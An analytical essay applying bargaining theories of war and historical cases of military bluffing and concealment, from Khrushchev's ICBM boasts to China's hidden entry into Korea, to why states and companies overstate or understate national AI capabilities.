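# State incentives to overstate or understate national AI capabilities

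## The bargaining model of war and what national AI capability means

Governments' beliefs about each other's strength in artificial intelligence shape what they demand, what they concede and whom they fear, so each has reasons to influence what the others believe. A government may overstate its AI capabilities to win concessions or deter a challenge, or understate them to avoid alarming a rival. Political scientists studied this kind of deception long before AI, mostly in connection with war. Their standard account treats a conflict between two states as a negotiation that either side can leave in order to fight.

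War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. The bargaining model tries to explain why they fight instead of sharing what they know about their strength, working out who would probably win, and settling. Much later work builds on the answer that the political scientist James Fearon gave in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

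### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute something divisible, such as land. A's share is x, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also loses A c_A and B c_B, in the same units as the prize, so war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a split to war if x is above p − c_A, and B prefers it if x is below p + c_B. Political scientists call the splits that both prefer to war the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war causes any loss.

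In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. They can fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. In whole dollars, every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than a fight.

The cost terms measure the costs of war, such as lives and money, against what a state stands to gain, so a state that cares a great deal about the issue has a low c. The model therefore uses c to represent resolve, which is how much cost a state is willing to bear over an issue. AI capability mainly affects p, which represents the state's strength, or what it is able to do.

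The result also assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks indivisibility is rarely the real obstacle, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The assumption might fit AI less well than it fits land. Some writers expect AI to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others, and two rivals could not share that. The leading state could still compensate its rival, if the rival trusted it to keep paying.

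### Why the two sides do not share the facts

If each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Milder optimism can also rule out a deal. If both put their chances at 65 per cent, each wants at least $45 and a deal is still possible, but at 75 per cent each wants at least $55 and it is not. In general, if A expects to win with probability p and B expects to win with probability r, the bargaining range disappears once p + r − 1 exceeds the combined costs of war as a share of the prize.

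Disagreement about strength is an old but incomplete explanation of war. Two rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must have private information, which is knowledge of its own strength or intentions that its rival lacks. Each side should then doubt its own estimate, and both could gain by sharing what they know, since that would help them see which settlements both prefer to war.

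But each also wants a good share, which stops them. Consider a version of the game in which A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. If A knows everything, it demands p + c_B, which is $70 in the money example, and B settles for $30. If B can persuade A that A would win only 40 per cent of the time, A asks for $60 instead, and B gains $10 without becoming any stronger. Fearon therefore argues that states have an incentive to "exaggerate their true willingness or capability to fight". They can also have an incentive to "conceal their capabilities or resolve", if disclosure would leave them vulnerable or spoil a first strike. In 1995, the theory behind exaggeration was firmer. Fearon conceded that nobody had worked out the logic of concealment and offered it only as plausible, though later models of hidden arming address it.

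If B simply tells A how strong or determined it is, the statement is cheap talk, meaning that B loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Suppose p is one half and A's own cost of war is $20. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that war would cost B $30 and a 30 per cent chance that it would cost B only $10. A can demand $60, which either kind of B accepts, or $80, which only the high-cost kind accepts. The larger demand is worth $65 to A on average, so A makes it and runs a 30 per cent risk of war. If announcing low costs could bring the demand down to $60, both kinds of B would do it, since even the high-cost B would then keep $40 rather than $20. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and still demands $80.

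Fearon proves the general result that when announcements are free, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The proof covers only uncertainty about B's costs and cases where A does not pick its demand at random.

The crisis of July 1914 illustrates this mechanism. Fearon recounts that on 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that St. Petersburg could not accept military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the real warning sounded no different from the bluster he expected.

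Free statements can carry weight in some settings. In a review of the later literature, *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) cites a model of arms races in which free communication drives the chance of a race towards zero, provided that states determined to arm whatever happens are very rare. Most states in the model would rather not arm if the other side holds back, so they share an interest in being understood. That shared interest is much weaker when two states are dividing a fixed prize, as in Fearon's game. The paper also cites a study of Berlin Crisis documents, which found that elites often gave more credence to private statements than to public ones. This finding fits poorly with a theory in which free statements carry no weight, though a private message between governments that expect to deal with each other again may not be entirely free.

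A state usually has to send a costly signal to be believed. This is an action that is informative because its costs would deter a state of the other type from copying it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and staking a leader's domestic standing on a threat. Such signals do not eliminate war by miscalculation, because some of them work by creating a real risk of war, which a determined state is more willing to accept than a bluffing one.

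### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon's main example of a dispute about strength is the Russo-Japanese War. During 1903 the two governments exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan repeatedly offered compromises. The Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions, because they thought their army could almost certainly beat Japan's and that Japan would not dare attack. Most European observers also thought Russia's army was stronger. At the imperial council of 4 February 1904 that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning therefore added up to well over 100 percent.

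Japan based its estimate on information Russia did not have. Japan's intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's new ally, had a better idea of this.

Japan could not use that knowledge to negotiate a better bargain. Simply claiming that its forces were good would not have persuaded Russia, since a weak Japan would have claimed the same. To be persuasive, Japan would have had to explain how it meant to win, and Russia could then have prepared for the plan that gave Japan an even chance in the war.

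The historical record supports the differing estimates, the Russian refusals and the Japanese offers. Fearon infers, in cautious terms, that Japan would have disclosed its military strength if it could have done so safely. Secrecy was probably not the only cause of the Russian error. One historian he cites calls the Russian view of the Japanese military derisory, which suggests contempt as much as missing information.

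Fearon himself raises a broader doubt about whether hidden strength often matters. If it did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes infer from an opponent's stubbornness that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, though leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suggests that limited ability to analyse a complicated situation may explain more disagreements about power than secrets do. This matters a good deal for AI, because the dispute there is about strength.

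### Strength is harder to bargain over than resolve

Later theory gives a reason to distinguish the two. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) studied what holds for every possible negotiating procedure, whether direct talks, mediation or arbitration. They used a theorem from economics that for any procedure, there is a simpler scheme that produces the same outcome and in which each side does best by reporting its private information truthfully. A procedure can therefore guarantee peace only if one of these truthful schemes does.

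When states know the odds of victory and are unsure only about how much harm the other would suffer from fighting, an arbitrator can prevent war by proposing a split that matches those odds. Both sides prefer that split to fighting, however resolute they are. When states are unsure about each other's strength and war would do little enough harm, no procedure can prevent war in every case.

The money example shows why, if each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state always beats a weak one and wins half the time against another strong one, so it expects to win 75 per cent of its wars. With war costing each side $20, it wants at least $55. In any arrangement that never ends in war, a weak state must do as well on average as a strong one, or it would pretend to be strong. Both states would then need $55, but there is only $100 to divide. Such an arrangement would become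 possible if an outsider added $10, or if war cost each side $25, which would lower a strong state's minimum to $50.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of peace, but it does not imply that war is likely. An all-out war between nuclear powers would presumably cause losses far above the threshold. If the result applies to the United States and China, it probably applies to less destructive forms of conflict such as sabotage. Fey and Ramsay also show that in a bargaining process that never ends in war, stronger states do no better than weaker ones. A state can benefit from secret strength only where some risk of war remains.

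### When both sides know the facts

Fearon's second mechanism can lead to war even when neither state has secrets. Suppose both states know that A will be much stronger in a few years. A would like to promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can enforce that promise. B may then prefer a preventive attack, meant to stop A from becoming stronger, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to invade. B gains from attacking when the shift in power is large relative to what it would lose in a war. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it gives a rising state a motive to look as though it is rising slowly.

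Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that the second mechanism is really separate, because preventive wars end in settlements that two fully informed states could have adopted at the start. For example, a state that fears an attack on its weapons programme could dismantle the programme. One objection is that its rival would have to be able to verify this, but that makes private information part of the problem again, which partly supports Gartzke. He also argues that there is a limit to what anyone can predict, and compares crises to poker, which only works as a game because players cannot see each other's cards. If uncertainty turns some crises into wars, the same uncertainty must be present in crises that end peacefully, so the theory can identify who has reason to bluff but not which bluff will end in war.

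*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies these models to AI. It describes two states competing for powerful AI, one of which might gain a decisive strategic advantage. That state privately knows whether it would use the advantage to override the other's sovereignty. It tries to prove that it would hold back, since a frightened rival might attack first, whereas a state in Fearon's signalling games tries to prove that it would fight. The paper acknowledges that the older games leave out some characteristic features of AI competition, but it adds that a state may misrepresent its willingness to hold back, as well as its strength and resolve.

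### What national AI capability covers

Bargaining models of war represent a country's strength as a single probability, its chance of winning. AI capability has several parts, which need not rise or fall together. One is the quality of a country's frontier models, the AI models among the most capable in existence at a given time. These include unreleased models, since a government might use them in an emergency. Others are compute (the chips and processing time that train and run AI models), the people who know how to build such systems, and the use that the armed forces and industry make of them. A country with the best model can run few copies of it if it has few chips, and a country with a weaker model may get more military value from it if its navy has spent years learning where the model fails. Comparisons of released models, a common basis for estimates of the gap between the United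 States and China, measure only part of a country's AI capability.

Even a complete inventory of AI capabilities would not settle p, the probability of winning. Fearon notes that analysts in different countries may disagree about how the same technology would affect a battle. Such disagreements should be common with AI because it has a short record in war, and they can persist even when neither government is hiding anything. Japan's army was also hard to assess because it was untested, although the Japanese had at least drilled it themselves.

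Japan's difficulty with proof also arises with AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), observes that an inspection to show which weapons a military lacks may also reveal which ones it has. This problem gets worse the more a technology is integrated into other systems. The paper is fairly optimistic about avoiding it with AI, because a state could keep the data centres where it trains its most advanced models separate from the computers that run AI for its military, and let inspectors see only the data centres. That would help with an agreement to limit training, but it would be less useful to a state that wanted to prove how good its military AI was.

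AI differs most from the bargaining models in who holds the information. Fearon treats each state as a single actor that knows its own strength. A general staff usually knows roughly how many divisions it has, but private companies build many of the leading AI systems, and their staff may know things about an unreleased system that no official does. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate results to investors or hide them from competitors, and a government that relies on their accounts may repeat an error in good faith. A false official claim about national AI capability is therefore weak evidence of an intent to deceive, unless there is evidence that the officials knew the claim was false. Even an entirely candid government might be unable to give its rival the full facts, and a rival with a good source inside a company might know more about that company's best system than the company's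 own government does.

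## Claiming more capability than one has

A government that exaggerates its strength may deter a rival or get a better bargain from it. It may also win over smaller states that want to be on the winning side, attract investment, and raise its leaders' prestige at home and abroad. A public claim reaches all these audiences at once, along with others the government would rather not reach. Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's weapons ambiguous partly to deter Iran, but the United States received the same message.

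### When a bluff pays

Suppose a state gains G if its rival believes a false claim and loses L if the rival exposes it, and the chance of exposure is d. The state gains on average from bluffing when (1 − d)G exceeds dL, or equivalently when d is below G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 15, the chance of exposure has to be below 0.4. At 0.3 the state gains 2.5 on average, and at 0.5 it loses 2.5. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real government would have to guess G, L and d.

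The chance of exposure depends on what the state claims. Anyone can test a released AI model, as outsiders have done with China's DeepSeek and Kimi K3, so a false claim about one would probably not last long. Claims about an unreleased model or military software are much harder to check. Exposure also damages a government's future credibility, because rivals who have caught it bluffing will be less likely to believe a true warning.

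The formula leaves out the harm that being believed can do to the bluffer, since a frightened rival may arm. If the rival's response reduces the gain from being believed from 10 to 4, the bluff is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 0.21.

### Bluffing with costly actions

Costly signals would end bluffing if their cost always deterred bluffers. Fearon modeled two pure kinds of costly signal, spending that the state cannot recover whatever happens and a commitment that harms the state only if it backs down. States did not end up bluffing in either model.

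Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a state that mobilises troops pays for them whatever happens and also becomes more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Some bluffing still occurs in his model.

In one of his examples, a defender holds territory that it values at 0.6. The challenger's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the challenger knows it. War would lower the defender's payoff by 0.2 and the challenger's by 0.35. The defender spends 0.07 on its forces. If the challenger then spends 0.33, resistance becomes so unattractive that the defender gives way. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.33 stay out. Those who value it above 0.42 would fight if the defender resisted, while those between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down.

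The defender initially thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that the challenger is a bluffer of this kind. When it sees the troops, it raises that to 13 per cent, because the least interested third of possible challengers have stayed at home. For the same reason, the chance that the challenger would really fight rises from 58 to 87 per cent, so the defender concedes. It could have deterred the bluffers by spending about 0.28 on its own forces, but the benefit would not have justified the spending.

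Bluffing disappears from the model once there is a real danger of war. When Slantchev cuts the challenger's cost of fighting to 0.01, the defender arms more heavily and the chance of war is 19 per cent. The challenger then has to spend 0.50 to make the defender give way, more than a state that does not mean to fight will spend.

The troops in this model are real and both sides can see them. The bluffer misrepresents its willingness to fight, so the result does not directly cover a state that lies about its strength. The closest AI equivalent might be a government that builds real military data centres to win a dispute it would never fight over.

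### Khrushchev's missile claims

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lied, or came very close to lying, about Soviet military strength. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev used these real achievements to suggest that the country also had a large missile force.

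The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the US agency that monitored foreign media, collected Nikita Khrushchev's public statements on ICBM production in *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959). In November 1957 he told the Hearst newspapers that the Soviet Union had been the first to produce an ICBM and could accumulate "the necessary stock" if disarmament talks failed. A year later he announced that production had been "successfully set up". In January 1959 he told a party congress that "serial production" was organised, and nine days later he added that this was no "idle boast". Time had also quoted him in 1957 proposing "a peaceful rocket contest just like a rifle-shooting match" to any American who doubted him.

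Khrushchev gave almost no figures that anyone could check. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service found only one article in the Soviet military press that gave a range and accuracy for the missile, and no senior official repeated its numbers. Khrushchev told the American senator Hubert Humphrey that an ICBM could fly 14,000 kilometres, but Soviet media never published the remark. In November 1959 he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he did not say how far they could fly.

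American analysts therefore had to study his wording. They noticed that he had moved from a Russian verb meaning "set up" to one meaning "organised" and then to one meaning "mastered", and that the official Soviet translators had begun to render "serial" production as "volume" production. This suggested to them that manufacture had progressed to higher stages. The method was reasonable for such a secretive country, but it let Moscow create an impression of growing output by changing a verb.

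US estimates of the Soviet force were far too high. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had predicted in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy had predicted 50 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force expected 700 by mid-1963. By June 1961, the joint estimate for mid-1961 was 50 to 100 launchers. Even this estimate was "probably too high", according to a September 1961 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

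An American reconnaissance satellite first returned film in August 1960. Analysts learned what a missile base looked like from the Soviet test ranges, then searched satellite photographs for similar sites elsewhere. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM bases were most likely. The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even that may have been too high. Khrushchev's son Sergei, who had worked as a missile engineer, recalled in a 2015 interview for the National Park Service's *Sergei Khrushchev* that the country had about six missiles when his father discussed the balance with President Kennedy. He gave the figure tentatively, more than fifty years after the event.

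The photographs also confirmed that part of the threat was real. The National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. According to the estimate, the Soviet Union had few ICBMs because the first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few and wait for a better one. If that is right, Khrushchev was boasting of serial production shortly after his government had decided against a large force. He must have known that the impression he gave was false, even if some of his sentences were defensible individually.

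It is less clear what Khrushchev gained from the claims. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treated them as an attempt to deceive the West for political ends. The largest concession he sought was the withdrawal of Western troops from Berlin, which he demanded in November 1958, but the troops stayed. He may have valued the prestige for its own sake. A Soviet journalist who had interviewed Kennedy recalled, in a transcript held by the National Security Archive, that Khrushchev constantly felt the country should become a superpower like America. It is hard to say whether the claims deterred anyone, since there is no sign that the United States was about to attack.

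The United States publicly exposed the Soviet exaggeration in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

By then the United States was already building up its nuclear forces. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1967) said the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. He explained that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", and said that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed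 so large an arsenal.

This partly supports the view that the bluff backfired. McNamara blamed uncertainty about what the Soviet Union would build next, and did not single out Khrushchev's boasts. The shock of Sputnik and an American election also pushed spending up, and the build-up continued for years after the photographs showed there was no gap. The boasts probably added to an American reaction that would have been large anyway. But if Khrushchev had admitted to having only a handful of missiles, Kennedy would have had a much harder time campaigning on a gap.

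### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The United States planned a bluff of its own in the 1980s. The Army ran four tests, called the Homing Overlay Experiment, of an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming missile warhead by colliding with it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, investigated allegations that the Army had faked the results and published its findings in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994).

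For the first two tests, in 1983, the Defense Department prepared to make a near miss look like a hit, so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defence and perhaps concede more in arms control talks. The deception plan did not affect the outcome of either test. The department dropped it before the third test, although some of the deception equipment stayed on the target.

The fourth test, in June 1984, was the one the Army had reported as a success, and the success was genuine. GAO concluded that the interceptor had found the target with its own infrared sensor and destroyed it by collision, not with an explosive charge. But the department had made the target easier for the sensor to detect without telling Congress. GAO thought the enhancement was reasonable given doubts about the sensor, and found that the Army had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. A reader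 could accept both findings and still think the department should have told Congress.

The intent to deceive is much better documented here than in Khrushchev's case, because the government's own records describe the plan. The plan produced no gain, since the fake hit never happened. The case also shows how hard it is to deceive only a rival. A faked hit would have misled American legislators as well as Soviet generals, at a time when Congress was deciding how much to spend on missile defence. The Defense Department never told Congress about the plan. The United States went on to invest about $30 billion in the Strategic Defense Initiative, its wider missile defence programme, and because of that spending some in Congress wanted the test results examined ten years later.

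In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken uses the experiment and real aircraft such as the B-2 bomber as case studies in how to reveal military capabilities for strategic effect. The aircraft are an easier case because a government that reveals a working bomber runs no risk of being exposed as bluffing. The worst that can happen is that the rival learns how to counter it.

### Who leads in AI, according to officials

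To judge whether a claim about AI is a bluff in the same sense, it helps to ask whether the claim was false, whether the speaker knew it was false, and whether the speaker stood to gain from being believed. It is almost always easy to see how the speaker could gain, so the third test proves little without the other two.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States was the leader in AI and that the administration intended to keep it that way. He was urging the allied governments in his audience to regulate lightly and use American technology, so he stood to gain from the claim. But it was not an overstatement, because American companies had the strongest models at the time and the country had the most compute.

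President Trump made a looser claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he said that the United States was leading China by a lot. His audience included investors in the room and voters at home. The claim is better described as a boast than a bluff, because "a lot" could mean six months or five years, so nobody could prove it false.

Other American officials have made the lead sound small. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told an industry conference in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House later said he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks was arguing against strict limits on American exports because he thought they would hand foreign markets to China. In the same week Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China's Huawei could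 make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That figure suggested the controls were working, although Kessler warned legislators not to take too much comfort from it.

The two men described different parts of AI capability, so both could have been right. Each emphasised the part that favoured his own policy. There is no evidence that either man doubted what he said.

Chinese leaders have generally claimed less. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. In July Premier Li Qiang told an international conference in Shanghai that a shortage of chips was holding AI back, and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Xi was more upbeat in his New Year message to the public at the end of the year, praising competition among Chinese models and breakthroughs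 in domestic chips, and describing China as one of the economies whose capacity for innovation was growing fastest. Neither leader claimed in these statements that China was ahead. The difference in tone fits the audiences, since a leader has more reason to stress gaps when urging officials to work harder than when addressing citizens at New Year.

None of these statements passes all three tests. This is weak evidence about how often governments bluff over AI, because the statements are all public and concern matters that outsiders can partly check. Given the Khrushchev case, it may be more useful to look at claims about unreleased or military systems, where rivals have less information.

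### Exaggerating the rival

Many exaggerations in this field concern the other side's strength, as the missile gap partly did. Khrushchev made the boasts, but American politicians and officers turned them into numbers. The highest numbers came from the Air Force, which operated the bombers and land-based missiles that a gap would justify. After the photographs cut the joint estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, the Air Force's intelligence chief held out for about 50. He argued that the Soviet Union had probably deployed its first ICBM, since the missile had been available early and had performed well in tests. Self-interest may have made this argument more convincing to him, but his estimate alone cannot show that he was insincere.

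Unlike an ordinary bluff, this kind of exaggeration is aimed at a legislature or a budget office, and its benefit is money or regulation. It hurts the speaker in bargaining with the rival, because it supports the rival's own claims to be strong. Exposure also tends to do the speaker little harm, because overstating a threat looks like prudence. Kennedy suffered no obvious penalty for warning of a missile gap that did not exist. With so little harm from exposure, L in the bluffing condition is small, and the exaggeration can be worthwhile even when exposure is likely.

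Companies have made the same argument in the debate over whether the United States should restrict chip exports to China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wants tighter controls. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, put the American lead in frontier models at six to nine months, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Chhabra said the lead could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. He claimed virtually all of China's leading laboratories were doing this.

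The chipmaker Nvidia wants looser export controls, and it too has warned that China is close. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. The company soon issued a milder statement from him, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" and America should win by attracting developers around the world. He argues that controls make American companies lose Chinese customers and push China to build its own chips.

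In 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling and said American firms should focus on innovation. Supporters of controls reply that chips are what China most obviously lacks, and Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai gives that claim some support. Both companies also have money at stake, since controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and close a large market to Nvidia.

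That is a reason to check their claims, though not enough to call them false. Chhabra's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead is a rough average across models, which outsiders can test against the models both countries have released. His estimate of what the lead would have been without distillation is much harder to check, because it depends on how well Chinese laboratories would have done with their own methods. The case for new restrictions also depends more on this second estimate, which implies that distillation, which Washington might be able to stop, has erased up to half of the potential lead, or more.

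## Hiding capability from rivals

A state that looks weaker than it is gives up bargaining power, because its rival will demand more. The state will accept that loss only if it gains something elsewhere.

A state that hides a capability may gain surprise, because an army does better against an unprepared enemy. Secrecy can also stop a rival from copying a valuable method or developing countermeasures, such as a patch for the software flaw that a cyberattack uses. And it can avoid alarming the rival, which might otherwise arm, restrict exports or speed up its own programme. Observers often cite this last motive to explain China's policy of hiding its strength, and it is more urgent for a state that fears attack.

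These motives call for different kinds of secrecy. To preserve surprise or avoid alarm, a state has to hide that it has the capability, or how much of it there is. To prevent countermeasures or copying, the state may only need to hide how the capability works.

### Why a strong state may imitate a weak one

Slantchev (2010) pointed out in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state has a reason to hide its strength from a rival if talks may fail. It wants to look strong while it is bargaining, but if war follows, it would rather have looked weak so that the enemy is unprepared. In standard models of crises, by contrast, a strong state wants its rival to know that it is strong.

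In Slantchev's model, a state demands a share of a prize, and its rival either accepts or fights. A rival that chooses to fight can first mobilise extra forces. Only the state knows whether it is strong or weak. Suppose its chances of winning are as follows (the numbers are illustrative, not Slantchev's).

| The state is | Rival does not mobilise | Rival mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% |
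| Weak | 40% | 35% |

The prize is $100, war costs each side $10, and mobilising costs the rival another $15. Mobilising is worth $30 to the rival against a strong state but only $5 against a weak one, so the rival mobilises only if it thinks the state is more than 40 per cent likely to be strong. Suppose the rival initially puts that chance at 50 per cent.

In the outcome Slantchev describes, a weak state always demands $66 and the rival accepts. A strong state sometimes demands $75, which reveals its strength. The rival refuses that demand 26 per cent of the time and mobilises, and the resulting war is worth only $40 to the state. On average, demanding $75 is worth $66 to the strong state, the same as demanding $66. The strong state demands $66 two-thirds of the time. A rival that receives this demand then puts the chance of facing a strong state at exactly 40 per cent, which is just too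 low to justify mobilising.

A modest demand is therefore poor evidence that a state is weak. So is the absence of a costly signal, because only a strong state could send one and it may prefer not to.

The rival always accepts $66 here, so the strong state never gets to surprise it in battle. But if the strong state would gain more from fighting even a prepared enemy than from the modest settlement, it makes the modest demand only when the rival might refuse and go to war unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

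He also found that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable. If the strong state's chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the rival mobilises whenever it puts the chance of facing a strong state above 29 per cent. The strong state then feigns weakness only 40 per cent of the time. A rival that fears a very damaging surprise takes precautions on weaker evidence, so it is harder to deceive.

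Slantchev suspects that this puts democracies at a disadvantage, because open debate reveals how willing they are to fight. He assumes that armies are easier to observe than intentions. The reverse may be true for unreleased AI models, which would reduce the disadvantage. If the rival could always tell the two kinds of state apart by their demands, the weak state would get only $50. The bold demand would also have to carry at least a 50 per cent risk of war, or weak states would copy it.

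### China's entry into the Korean War

Slantchev's main case is China's intervention in Korea in 1950. By late September, United Nations forces under American command had defeated the North Korean army in the south, and Washington was deciding whether to pursue it across the 38th parallel. China warned against this in public statements and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. But American officials saw no large Chinese force crossing the border, no air-raid preparations in Beijing and no economic mobilisation, and concluded that the risk of intervention was negligible.

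By late November the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They took roundabout mountain roads and camouflaged themselves, their animals and their equipment during the day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft passed, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On 24 November General MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, but a Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

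The strategist Thomas Schelling found the secrecy of China's entry into the Korean War hard to explain, since a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN forces to stop advancing. Slantchev answers that a visible army might have deterred the Americans, but if it had not, American aircraft could have destroyed it before it fought, and Washington could have sent more troops.

The record shows that China marched in secret, but its motive has to be inferred. Slantchev built the model partly to explain this case, so the case is not an independent test of it. China may simply have preferred to fight, though he finds that highly dubious. There is some evidence that China deliberately kept its demand modest, as it said at one point that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if the Americans stayed south of it. Whatever China's motive, the Americans badly misjudged it by treating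 the absence of visible preparation as evidence of weakness.

### When states reveal secret weapons

Political scientists call a weapon a clandestine capability if it loses much of its value once a rival knows about it. Unlike a new tank, a cyberattack on a missile may not work after the enemy learns of it, because the enemy can repair the flaw it uses. But a clandestine capability is of little use for deterrence while it stays secret, because rivals don't know there is anything to fear.

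Most earlier writers thought states would rarely reveal military capabilities that depend on secrecy. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, the political gains from revealing a capability can be worth the military loss. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the state could replace it, and if the rival may be unable to develop a countermeasure.

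Green and Long's main evidence comes from the hunt for Soviet submarines. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) recounts that the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would build quieter boats. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union responded much as American officials had feared, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. In their longer study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, Green and Long found that American choices about secrecy fitted both of their conditions. However, this is one well-studied rivalry, and the spy ring is better evidence of the harm exposure does than of how governments decide what to hide.

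According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Washington apparently hid the programme because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

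A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft existed, and apparently fed it false technical information about them. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Reviewing Green and Long's study in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) recommends this kind of partial disclosure. He adds that forces that never practise with a hidden weapon may use it badly.

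Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, also considered the danger that the technology itself would spread. A rival that learns what is possible might build its own version instead of a countermeasure, and other countries might do the same. This is often the main worry with AI, though it may be secondary for a weapon such as a jammer.

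### Software flaws, training methods and computing clusters

If a government's AI model finds a flaw in a rival's software, Green and Long's second condition favours secrecy, since the rival can usually patch the flaw once it learns of it. Their first condition may favour disclosure, because a model that finds flaws quickly can replace any that the government reveals. The government might therefore reveal one flaw as a warning and keep the rest secret. This would work less well against a rival whose own models were finding and fixing flaws just as fast.

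A rival that learns of a training method has nothing to patch, but it may copy the method, perhaps within months, and wipe out the lead. A government or company can publish a model's test results and withhold the method, much as the United States disclosed that it had stealth technology but not how it worked. Competitors can still infer from impressive results, however, that there is something worth looking for.

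A large computing cluster loses little of its value when a rival learns of it, because the rival cannot neutralise it with a software patch and, if short of advanced chips, cannot quickly build its own. Both of Green and Long's conditions matter less here. The main remaining reason to play down a cluster is to avoid alarming a rival that controls the supply of chips or could speed up its own programme. A state may also disclose the cluster but hide what it is training there.

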